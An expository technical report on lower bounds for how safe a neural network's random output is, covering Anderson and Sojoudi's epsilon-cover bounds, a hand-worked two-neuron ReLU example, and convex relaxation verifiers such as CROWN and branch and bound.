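# Surrogate output sets and epsilon-covers: lower bounds on how safe a neural network's random output is

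## Random outputs, safety levels and the two kinds of surrogate set

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each class of object the photograph might show. Once training has fixed the network's parameters, the same input always gives the same output, but in practice the input is rarely exact. A camera sensor adds noise, so two photographs of the same road sign taken a moment apart differ slightly in every pixel and get slightly different scores. If the input X follows a probability distribution, the output Y = f(X) is also random, and anyone relying on the network will want to know how likely Y is to be acceptable. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, known as probabilistic verification,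 as finding the probability that the output meets given safety constraints when the input has a given distribution.

An exact answer is impractical to compute for most networks of useful size, so the usual substitute is a guaranteed lower bound. One way to get such a bound is to replace the set of all possible outputs, which tends to have a complicated shape, with a simpler set and find the least safe point in it. Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi of the University of California, Berkeley, defined the vocabulary for this approach in a 2020 preprint, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. The definitions below follow the long 2022 version of their later paper, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*.

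### Three robustness levels

Suppose the clean photograph belongs to class i, but noise might make the network give a rival class j a higher score. The margin is the score of class i minus the score of class j. While it is positive, the network scores the correct class above j.

The general definition replaces this difference of two scores with any weighted sum of the outputs. The safe set is a half-space, that is, everything on one side of a flat boundary:

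safe set = { y : a·y + b ≥ 0 }

The safety level of an output y is s(y) = a·y + b, where a is a list of weights, one for each entry of y, a·y is the weighted sum of the entries, and b is a constant. The output is safe exactly when s(y) is nonnegative. For the classifier, a has 1 in the place of class i, −1 in the place of class j and 0 everywhere else, and b is 0.

The input set is the support of the distribution of X, roughly all the inputs that can occur. The output set O is the image of the input set under f. Anderson and Sojoudi use these to define three levels.

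The deterministic robustness level is the lowest safety level over all possible outputs:

r* = inf { s(y) : y ∈ O }

The infimum (inf) is the lowest value, or the number the values get arbitrarily close to from above if they never reach it. If r* ≥ 0, every possible output is safe.

The approximate robustness level is the same minimum over a surrogate output set C:

r̂(C) = inf { s(y) : y ∈ C }

Nothing in this formula ties C to the network. Whether r̂(C) means anything depends entirely on how C relates to the outputs.

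The probabilistic robustness level, for a tolerated failure probability ε, is the largest value that the output's safety level reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε:

r̄(ε) = sup { r : P(s(Y) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε }

This is a quantile of the safety level. For ε below 1, r̄(ε) ≥ 0 exactly when the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

How safe a network looks can depend on how much risk its user accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noisy photographs give a margin of 4 with probability 0.90, a margin of 1 with probability 0.08, and a margin of −3 with probability 0.02. Then r* = −3, because the bad case can occur. But r̄(0.10) = 4, since the margin is 4 with probability 0.90, and r̄(0.05) = 1, since the margin is at least 1 with probability 0.98. At ε = 0.01, the bad case's probability of 0.02 exceeds the tolerance, so r̄(0.01) = −3.

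For some distributions, r* is useless. Gaussian noise, for example, is unbounded, so the input set contains every possible image, including images that look nothing like the original, and r* counts them all equally, however unlikely they are. This is Anderson and Sojoudi's main reason for preferring r̄(ε) when the disturbance is random.

### Why the lowest safety level is hard to compute

The output set is generally not convex, so the straight line between two possible outputs can pass through points that the network never produces. For example, a network that maps a number x between −1 and 1 to the pair (x, |x|) has a V-shaped output set. The points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) belong to this set, but the point halfway between them, (0, 1), does not.

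The safety level is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), so its lowest value over any set equals its lowest value over that set's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. Filling in the V therefore doesn't change this minimum. A convex surrogate with no loss always exists, even when the output set is nonconvex, and the difficulty is finding it.

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If every unit output its sum unchanged, the search for an unsafe output would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly (lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, 2026). With ReLUs, the network is affine only on separate pieces of the input space, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. In *Parameterized Hardness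 of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give the standard upper bound on the number of pieces, which is of order n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer, and d input dimensions. For three layers, 100 units per hidden layer and ten inputs, this bound is of order 10⁴⁰.

Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether r* is negative means deciding whether some allowed input leads to an unsafe output. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the instance's size unless P = NP. P = NP is widely believed to be false, but the question was still open in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reported on a public attempt to settle it with AI agents. Katz and colleagues put forward the hardness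 result for ReLU networks in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs are active, because k units allow up to 2ᵏ patterns, and fixing a pattern leaves only a linear program.

Restricting the network does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking a bound on one output of a network with one hidden layer is intractable for every input set that contains an open set, so the hardness does not depend on an oddly shaped input set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that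 verification is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four units. Froese, Grillo and colleagues showed in 2025 that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

These results concern the hardest instances, and exact verifiers do solve many particular ones. Still, the results explain why a general method has to accept a bound. Computing the exact probability instead of checking the worst case is also hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting a network's unsafe input configurations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check.

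### The superset bound

Suppose the surrogate C is a superset, meaning that it contains every possible output. Then

r̂(C) ≤ r* ≤ r̄(ε) for every ε between 0 and 1.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Every point of O is also a point of C. The minimum over C therefore runs over all the points that the minimum over O runs over, and perhaps more, and extra points can only lower it. So r̂(C) ≤ r*.
2. The random output lies in O with probability 1, and every point of O has a safety level of at least r*. So P(s(Y) ≥ r*) = 1, which is at least 1 − ε.
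3. Step 2 makes r* one of the values r that qualify in the definition of r̄(ε). Since r̄(ε) is the supremum of the qualifying values, r* ≤ r̄(ε).

If r̂(C) is nonnegative, the network is safe for every input in the input set. A negative r̂(C) is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the unsafe point of C. Such a bound is conservative, meaning that it is valid but lower than the true value. Methods that build supersets use the network's weights to carry bounds on the possible values forward through the layers.

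Anderson and Sojoudi add that r* = r̄(0), so the worst-case level is the probabilistic level with zero tolerance. This is true for continuous networks, which include all ReLU networks. Their setting also allows discontinuous measurable functions, for which the equality can fail because a function may take a very unsafe value at a single input that has probability zero.

The weakness of the superset bound is that r̂(C) cannot exceed r* for any choice of C, as the chain of inequalities shows. In the example with the three margins, no superset can give a bound better than −3, even for a user who would accept a 5% risk.

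### The ε-cover bound

Anderson and Sojoudi's remedy is to ask less of the surrogate. A set C is an ε-cover of the output set if

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε

so that C contains the random output with probability at least 1 − ε. (The long version also requires C to be measurable, which only ensures that the probability exists.) For any ε-cover,

r̂(C) ≤ r̄(ε).

This proof is just as short, and it appears already in the 2020 preprint.

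1. By the definition of r̂(C), every point y in C has s(y) ≥ r̂(C).
2. So whenever Y falls in C, its safety level is at least r̂(C). The event on the left can happen only together with the event on the right, which gives P(Y ∈ C) ≤ P(s(Y) ≥ r̂(C)).
3. C is an ε-cover, so 1 − ε ≤ P(Y ∈ C). Joining this to step 2 gives P(s(Y) ≥ r̂(C)) ≥ 1 − ε.
4. Hence r̂(C) is one of the qualifying values in the definition of r̄(ε), and cannot exceed their supremum.

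The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, the noise distribution or the shape of C. Convexity matters only for computing r̂(C) afterwards.

The gain comes from dropping the comparison with r*. In the example, suppose C contains the outputs with margins 4 and 1 and no point with a margin below 1. It does not contain the bad outputs, which have probability 0.02, so it is a 0.02-cover. Its approximate robustness level is r̂(C) = 1, four units above r*, and it is correct to conclude that the margin is at least 1 with probability at least 0.98.

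The bound can also be tight. The half-space of all points whose safety level is at least r̄(ε) is an ε-cover, and its lowest safety level is r̄(ε). Specifying this half-space requires knowing r̄(ε) already, but its existence means that any slack comes from the choice of C, not from the inequality.

When a network sorts images into ten classes, the correct class must score higher than each of the other nine, which gives nine half-spaces. The usual approach is to divide the tolerance ε equally among nine sets. If each set fails to contain the output with probability at most ε/9, the probability that at least one fails is at most ε, so their intersection is an ε-cover.

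### What an ε-cover may include and leave out

Despite its name, an ε-cover may leave out parts of the output set, as in the example. It can also be far larger than the output set, because including regions where no output falls does not reduce its coverage. The whole output space is an ε-cover for every ε, but it is useless because the safety level has no lower bound there.

Anderson and Sojoudi illustrate the danger in the 2020 preprint by drawing a disc and an ellipse around a line segment. For a numerical example, suppose the possible outputs form the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and the safety level is the second coordinate plus 1. Every output then has level 1. The smallest disc that contains the segment has radius 2 and reaches down to (0, −2), a point the network never outputs. The level there is −1, so the disc cannot certify that the outputs are safe. An ellipse of the same width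 also contains the segment but can reach only 0.2 below it, which gives a lower bound of 0.8 on the safety level.

A surrogate set can therefore achieve one of two aims without the other. Localization means identifying where in the output space the outputs lie, and certification means proving that they are safe. The disc in this example localizes the outputs crudely but does not certify them. The half-space of the previous section gives the best possible certificate but almost no information about where the outputs lie.

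The term ε-cover has an older and more common meaning in metric geometry, where ε is a distance, and this has caused confusion. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes* (2020) gives the usual definition: a subset of a space is an ε-cover if every point of the space lies within distance ε of some point of the subset. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a thesis in learning theory, uses the term the same way, and Roch and Lin (2021), in *Lecture 18*, call the same object an ε-net. Such a cover is typically a finite list of points, and the question is usually how few points are enough.

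Neither the metric nor the probabilistic sense of "ε-cover" implies the other. Let the output be uniform on the interval from 0 to 10, and let ε = 0.1. The fifty points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, ..., 9.9 form a metric 0.1-cover, but not a probabilistic one, because the output equals one of them with probability zero. The interval from 1 to 10 contains the output with probability 0.9, so it is a 0.1-cover in Anderson and Sojoudi's probabilistic sense, but it is not a metric 0.1-cover because the point 0 is one unit away from it. This report always uses "ε-cover" in the probabilistic sense.

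### ε and δ

Checking that a set is an ε-cover requires some knowledge of the distribution of Y, which is usually unknown. But one can draw random inputs, run the network on each and fit a set to the outputs. This introduces another probability, δ, which is easy to confuse with ε.

For a fixed set C, the tolerance ε limits the chance that a fresh output falls outside C. But C is computed from random samples, and an unlucky draw may contain only well-behaved inputs, in which case C will be too small. A guarantee with confidence 1 − δ means that the procedure yields an ε-cover with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the samples.

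If a network's output is unsafe with probability 0.1, twenty independent test inputs will all produce safe outputs with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even after such a test, the next output would still be unsafe with probability 0.1. Testing more inputs doesn't change the network, but it makes this misleading result less likely. With a hundred inputs, the probability that every output is safe falls to about 0.003%.

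This form of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" in learning theory. For Anderson and Sojoudi, the set is approximately correct if it misses at most a share ε of outputs, and probably so if this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Over the random draw of both the samples and the next input, the chance that the next output falls outside the set is at most ε + δ. In practice δ adds little to that sum. The number of samples their method needs grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so they can set δ to 0.00001 while keeping ε at 0.05 or 0.1.

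Both probabilities assume that the samples are independent and come from the distribution the network will encounter in use. If the vehicle's camera is noisier than the laboratory camera, for example, neither probability can be relied on.

### Noise is not an adversary

An ε-cover bound allows unsafe inputs to exist as long as the noise produces them with total probability at most ε. However, an adversary who can choose the input could use a single unsafe input every time.

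When inputs have many dimensions, random perturbations must be much larger than adversarial ones to cause an error. If a classifier's decision boundary is flat, an adversary can push the input straight at it, whereas a random push in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the corresponding result: random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it causes an error. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that factor is 28. In a worked example with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a linear classifier at least 15 times more robust to uniform random noise than to adversarial noise. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found the same pattern in experiments with modern, nonlinear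 classifiers on standard datasets. Random perturbations took many attempts to change a label, and had to be much larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation for the same image.

Random noise can still be harmful. Anderson and Sojoudi cite earlier measurements in which small uniform noise caused error rates well above 10% in networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

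They call the random and adversarial settings disjoint and advise studying them with separate methods. The advice seems sound, but a guarantee for the adversarial setting also holds in the random one, because r* ≤ r̄(ε). A superset with r̂(C) ≥ 0 therefore protects against both noise and an adversary confined to the input set, while an ε-cover with r̂(C) ≥ 0 protects only against noise.

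## A two-neuron network worked out by hand

To show how localization and certification can come apart, Anderson and Sojoudi use a network so small that elementary geometry is enough to find every robustness level exactly. It has two inputs and two neurons, and each neuron applies a ReLU to one coordinate:

f(x₁, x₂) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂))

The random input X is uniform on the diamond |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| ≤ 1, whose corners are (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

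### The output set

The first coordinate is never negative in the diamond, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second ReLU leaves the upper half unchanged and moves every point of the lower half straight up to the horizontal axis. For example, (1.2, −0.5) becomes (1.2, 0). The output set is therefore the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1).

The output is not uniform on this triangle. The lower half of the diamond has half its area, so the output lies on the triangle's bottom edge with probability 1/2, even though the edge has no area. The remaining probability is spread evenly over the triangle. Along the edge, outputs are most common in the middle, where the diamond is deepest, and become rare towards the corners.

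This kind of concentration can arise in any ReLU network. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) explains that when the matrix for an affine region lacks full rank, the network maps that region to a set with fewer dimensions. In the lower half of the diamond, the matrix multiplies x₂ by zero, which flattens a triangle of inputs into a segment.

### A safe set that contains every output

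Anderson and Sojoudi's safe set is y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0. No output has a negative second coordinate, and some have y₂ = 0, so r* = 0.5 and the network is safe for every possible input. The safety level is exactly 0.5 with probability 1/2, so tolerating some risk does not improve the bound, and r̄(ε) = 0.5 for every ε up to 0.5. Therefore, neither a superset nor a 0.1-cover can give a bound above 0.5.

Now suppose the surrogate set has to be a disc. The lowest safety level over a disc is the level at its centre minus the radius times the length of the vector a, which is 1 here. The triangle has a right angle at (1, 1), so the smallest disc containing it has the bottom edge as its diameter. This disc has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. The safety level at its lowest point, (1, −1), is −0.5, so the disc does not certify safety. About a fifth of its area is in the unsafe region, where the network never produces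 an output.

A larger disc does better. If the centre is at (1, c) with c ≥ 0, the disc needs a radius of √(1 + c²) to reach the corners (0, 0) and (2, 0), and it then contains (1, 1) as well. The disc extends below the bottom edge by

√(1 + c²) − c

This distance shrinks as c grows, because a larger circle is flatter where it passes under the edge. The distance is 1 for c = 0, 0.5 for c = 0.75, and about 0.05 for c = 10. Every disc with c ≥ 0.75 therefore certifies the network, and the bound approaches 0.5 as c increases.

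Since raising the centre always improves the bound, there is no best disc unless size carries some cost. Anderson and Sojoudi subtract 0.1 times the squared radius from the lowest safety level and maximize the result, which is one instance of a more general optimization. For the discs above, the quantity to maximize is

0.5 + c − √(1 + c²) − 0.1(1 + c²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − c/√(1 + c²) = 0.2c, so c ≈ 1.18. The radius is then about 1.55 and the lowest safety level about 0.13, so this disc certifies the network even though its area is 2.4 times that of the smallest disc. If the penalty weight exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27, the optimal centre falls below 0.75 and the disc no longer certifies the network.

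The half-plane y₂ ≥ 0 gives the exact value, 0.5, but hardly localizes the outputs.

The problem comes from fixing a class of shapes in advance and choosing its smallest member, rather than from tightness itself. The tightest convex superset is the triangle, which also gives 0.5. So does the enclosing box [0, 2] × [0, 1], whose area of 2 is smaller than that of any enclosing disc. The smallest disc has to extend beyond the triangle somewhere, and choosing it by size does not keep the extra area out of the unsafe region.

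### The same example with samples

Anderson and Sojoudi fitted two discs to the same sampled outputs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. For discs in the plane, their sample-size rule gives 291 samples at these settings. The first disc was the smallest one containing the samples, following a 2020 method by Devonport and Arcak for estimating output sets. A substantial part of it lay outside the safe set, so it did not certify the network. The second disc maximized the penalized safety level and did certify the network. They concluded that a good estimate of the output set may not be the best set for judging safety.

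Sampling changes the geometry only slightly. The leftmost of 291 sampled outputs is on average about 0.07 from the corner (0, 0), so the smallest disc around the samples has a radius a little over 0.9. The lowest safety level in that disc is still well below zero.

The caption to the paper's figure calls this disc the tightest ε-cover, which is not quite accurate. It is the smallest disc around all the samples, and it typically contains far more than 90% of the probability. A 0.1-cover may leave out a tenth of the probability, and the triangle's corners are the obvious part to drop. A numerical search shows that the smallest disc containing the output with probability 0.9 has its centre near (1, 0.19), a radius near 0.71 and a lowest safety level near −0.02, so it narrowly fails to certify the network. The disc with centre (1, 0.3) and radius 0.75 contains the output with probability 0.91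 and has a lowest safety level of 0.05, so it certifies the network at ε = 0.1. It is also smaller than any disc that contains the whole triangle.

Anderson and Sojoudi's point therefore holds even for exact 0.1-covers, since the smallest one fails where a slightly larger one succeeds. But their version fails mostly because the disc must reach corners where the output rarely falls.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives similar advice about prediction sets, which contain an unknown label with a prescribed probability. For a risk-averse decision maker, it recommends choosing the set that maximizes the resulting utility, rather than optimizing the set's size, while keeping the required coverage.

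### A safe set that some outputs leave

In the example so far, a superset does as well as any ε-cover could, but this fails for the same network with the safe set below. This variation is an illustration that does not come from Anderson and Sojoudi. Let an output be safe when y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.9, so its safety level is 1.9 − y₁ − y₂.

The sum y₁ + y₂ reaches its maximum of 2 along the triangle's right-hand edge, from (2, 0) to (1, 1), so r* = −0.1. The enclosing box gives a bound of −1.1, because its corner (2, 1) has a sum of 3, and the smallest enclosing disc gives about −0.51. The triangle itself gives −0.1, and no superset of it can give a higher bound, since each one contains (2, 0), where the safety level is −0.1. These bounds would stay negative however precisely one analysed the network, because it does produce unsafe outputs.

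To find out how often, let t be a number between 0 and 1 and consider the inputs for which y₁ + y₂ exceeds 2 − t.

1. In the upper half of the diamond, the output equals the input. This half has area 1, and the points whose sum is at most 2 − t form a smaller triangle of area (2 − t)²/4. The remaining strip has area 1 − (2 − t)²/4 = t − t²/4.
2. In the lower half, y₂ = 0, so the sum is just x₁. It exceeds 2 − t in a small triangle at the right-hand corner, which has area t²/2.
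3. The two areas add up to t + t²/4. The diamond has area 2, so the probability is half of this sum:

P(y₁ + y₂ > 2 − t) = t/2 + t²/8

An output is unsafe when its sum exceeds 1.9. This corresponds to t = 0.1 and has probability 0.05125. To find the probabilistic robustness level at ε = 0.1, we solve t/2 + t²/8 = 0.1, which gives t = √4.8 − 2 ≈ 0.191. The sum is therefore at most about 1.809 with probability 0.9, and r̄(0.1) ≈ 1.9 − 1.809 = 0.091.

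Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* that this calculation extends to ReLU networks whose input density is piecewise polynomial on a bounded box. They divide the input space into the polytopes on which the network is affine, find the part of each polytope where the output is below a given threshold, integrate the density over that part and add the results. For a small network that classifies iris flowers from two measurements, the exact distribution agreed almost perfectly with simulation. The two-neuron network needs only two polytopes, but for larger networks the number can quickly become too large for the method to be practical.

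### An ε-cover that proves safety

Take as surrogate set the half-plane

C = { y : y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.81 }

With t = 0.19, the formula gives a probability of 0.0995 that the output falls outside C, so C is a 0.1-cover. The lowest safety level in C is 1.9 − 1.81 = 0.09, which is positive, so by the ε-cover bound the output is safe with probability at least 0.9. The true probability is 0.949.

C succeeds because it leaves out a strip along the triangle's right-hand edge that contains every unsafe output. A superset of the output set has to include this strip. In this example, C can also be made to localize the outputs by intersecting it with the output set. The intersection is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.81, 0) and (0.905, 0.905), which has the same coverage and lowest safety level as C.

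Besides covering enough probability, a good ε-cover uses its tolerance to leave out the least safe outputs. The disc with centre (1, 0.3) and radius 0.75 also leaves out about 9% of the probability, but it contains unsafe points, and its lowest safety level for this safe set is −0.46.

The half-plane that attains r̄(0.1) has its boundary at about 1.809, just inside the boundary of C. In decision theory, r̄(ε) is called the value-at-risk. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves the corresponding result for choosing actions under uncertainty.

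The certificate also depends on the tolerance. At ε = 0.05, r̄(ε) is about −0.002, and no 0.05-cover can prove the network safe, because slightly more than 5% of its outputs are unsafe.

The table compares the sets under both safe sets. A dash means that the safety level has no lower bound on the set.

| Surrogate set | Probability of containing the output | Lowest level, safe set y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0 | Lowest level, safe set y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.9 |
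|---|---|---|---|
| Output set (triangle), giving r* | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Box [0, 2] × [0, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Smallest enclosing disc: centre (1, 0), radius 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.51 |
| Penalized disc: centre (1, 1.18), radius 1.55 | 1 | 0.13 | −2.47 |
| Half-plane y₂ ≥ 0 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Smallest disc with coverage 0.9: centre (1, 0.19), radius 0.71 | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Disc: centre (1, 0.3), radius 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.46 |
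| Half-plane y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.81 | 0.90 | – | 0.09 |
| Triangle cut off at y₁ + y₂ = 1.81 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Best possible bound at ε = 0.1, r̄(0.1) | | 0.5 | 0.091 |

The penalized disc and the half-plane y₂ ≥ 0 both certify the network for the first safe set but give the two worst results for the second. Both were chosen for the first safe set and extend far upwards, which is harmless under that set but unsafe under the second.

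A sampling method may not find a good ε-cover even when one exists. C came from an exact calculation of the output's distribution. Anderson and Sojoudi's method requires the surrogate set to contain every sampled output, so a single unsafe sample makes the bound negative. With 5.1% of outputs unsafe, the probability that 291 samples are all safe is about 2 in 10 million. Their method would almost certainly fail to certify this network at ε = 0.1, even though the network meets that standard. To find a cover like C from samples, a method must be able to discard some of them.

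## Convex supersets computed from the network's weights

The methods below enclose every possible output of a network without sampling, even when the network is too large to work out by hand. They start from a convex set of inputs, usually a box, and use the weights to compute an enclosure for each layer in turn. Weighted sums are easy to handle because an affine map turns one convex polytope into another. ReLUs are harder, and the methods differ mainly in what they replace a ReLU with.

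### Three enclosures of the same layer

Take a layer with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two units:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let the safety level be 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. If both units are active, their outputs sum to 2x₁, and if only one is active, its output is at most 2. So y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2, and r* = 0.5. The output set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

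**Intervals.** A box is the enclosure that takes the least computation. Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value of each unit from the ranges of the units before it, in roughly the time it takes to run the network twice. Here both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2, so both outputs lie between 0 and 2. The box [0, 2] × [0, 2] includes the corner (2, 2), where the safety level is −1.5, because the method bounds each unit separately and doesn't track which values can occur together. The network could reach that corner only if x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ were both 2, which is impossible for inputs in this range.

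**Straight lines.** Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. If l < 0 < u the unit is unstable, and two lines bound it:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. Together with the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1, it encloses the graph in a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the example, the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both units, and adding the two bounds gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The resulting polytope is the box with its far corner cut off, and its lowest safety level is −0.5. The slack comes from treating each unit separately. At the input (1, 0), the upper line allows each unit an output of 1.5, although each unit outputs exactly 1.

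**Semidefinite relaxation** describes the ReLU with quadratic constraints instead of linear ones. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. The relaxation treats every product of two variables as a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these products be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is. Because the matrix includes products of variables from different units, the relaxation preserves relations between those units.

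1. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. The relaxation thus replaces each number by a vector, and reads off its value as its component along a fixed unit vector e.
2. The equation y² = zy puts the vector y on the sphere that has z as a diameter. The largest possible component of y along e is half the sum of z's own component and z's length.
3. Adding the two units gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2. Since x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1, the squares of these two lengths add up to at most 4, and the lengths themselves to at most 2√2.

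So y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, the lowest safety level is about 0.09, and the layer is certified safe. Some slack remains because vectors are less constrained than numbers. The sum and difference of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 each have length √2, for a total of about 2.83, whereas the absolute values of the sum and difference of two numbers between −1 and 1 never total more than 2. The extra precision requires a matrix with a row for every input and every unit. The number of entries grows with the square of the network's size, and the solving time grows even faster.

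| Enclosure | Shape | Largest y₁ + y₂ | Lowest safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Box | 4 | −1.5 |
| Lines | Polytope | 3 | −0.5 |
| Semidefinite | Convex set, possibly with a curved boundary | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| Exact output set | Triangle | 2 | 0.5 |

### The backward pass of CROWN

With several layers, the best bound that the triangles permit is the solution of a linear program with a variable for every unit. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, is much faster. It picks one line for each unit and substitutes backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate it on a toy network with inputs −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3:

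a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
c = max(0, 4a − 2b), d = max(0, 2a + b)
f = −2c + d

Interval arithmetic gives a ≤ 7, b ≤ 18, −36 ≤ 4a − 2b ≤ 28, and f ≥ −56. For f to equal −56, c would have to be 28 while d is 0, but c can reach 28 only if a = 7, and then d is at least 14. CROWN accounts for this dependence between c and d.

1. Since c enters f with a negative weight, a lower bound on f needs the upper line for c, which is c ≤ 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. The sum 2a + b is never negative, so d equals it exactly. Substituting both gives f ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.
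2. Now a has a negative weight and b a positive one. The upper line for a is (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5), and the lower line for b, with α = 0, is zero. This gives f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.
3. Over the box of inputs, the right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, where it equals −42.

The true minimum is −33. Choosing better lower lines can narrow the gap. With α ≈ 0.08 for b in step 2, the bound rises to −40.7, and a later version called α-CROWN searches for such slopes automatically. But most of the gap comes from one loose intermediate bound. The interval for 4a − 2b runs up to 28, while the sum's true maximum is 22. Repeating the steps with 22 gives −34.6, which recovers more than 7 of the 9 units lost.

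One backward pass bounds one weighted sum of the outputs, so the surrogate set is a half-space. This half-space certifies safety but only loosely constrains where the outputs lie. Bounding more weighted sums the same way gives a polytope.

### How tight a convex relaxation can be

The convex hull of the output set always gives r* exactly, so convexity by itself does not loosen the bound. The looseness comes from convexifying too early, inside the network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, credit Salman and colleagues (2019) with the first result of this kind, that even the tightest relaxation that handles each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general.

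The triangle relaxation can be loose even for the maximum of two numbers. A network can compute max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation bounds the second term above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The bound on the maximum is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Mao and colleagues report that Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes this function.

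Convex relaxations work better for functions of one variable. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every convex, continuous, piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Multi-neuron relaxations, which enclose several ReLUs jointly, do the same for the nonconvex ones.

Mao and colleagues proved that enclosing any number of neurons jointly does not remove the barrier entirely, even if the relaxation takes the exact convex hull of every layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on the first layer's actual output set. But the convex hull of that set also contains (1,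 1), the midpoint between the tips of the spikes, where the function is 0. A verifier that passes the hull on to the next layer therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however precise its later steps are.

For every number T, some network has a true minimum at least T above the relaxed one. The problem remains when any fixed number of consecutive layers are enclosed jointly, and it also occurs with the smooth activations sigmoid and tanh. Mao and colleagues found two ways to avoid it. One is to rewrite the network with additional ReLUs that leave its function unchanged but make the layerwise hulls exact. The other is to divide the input set into convex pieces and bound each separately, which requires fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

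### Splitting into cases

The best verifiers split the problem into cases. In the toy network, d is always active and the other three units are unstable, so there are at most eight activation patterns. Within each pattern f is affine, so a linear program can minimize it, and the lowest of these minima is exactly −33.

Branch and bound avoids working through every pattern by computing a quick bound for each case, dropping the cases that the bound proves safe, and splitting only the rest. Suppose the safety level is f + 40. CROWN's lower bound of −42 on f is too low to certify safety, and so is the −40.7 from the best choice of slope. Splitting on the sign of 4a − 2b gives two cases. If it is negative, then c = 0 and f = d, which is at least 0. If it is positive, then f = −6a + 5b, and linear bounds with a well-chosen slope give f ≥ −36.75. Both bounds are above −40, so one split is enough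 to certify safety. In the worst case, however, the number of cases doubles with every unstable unit.

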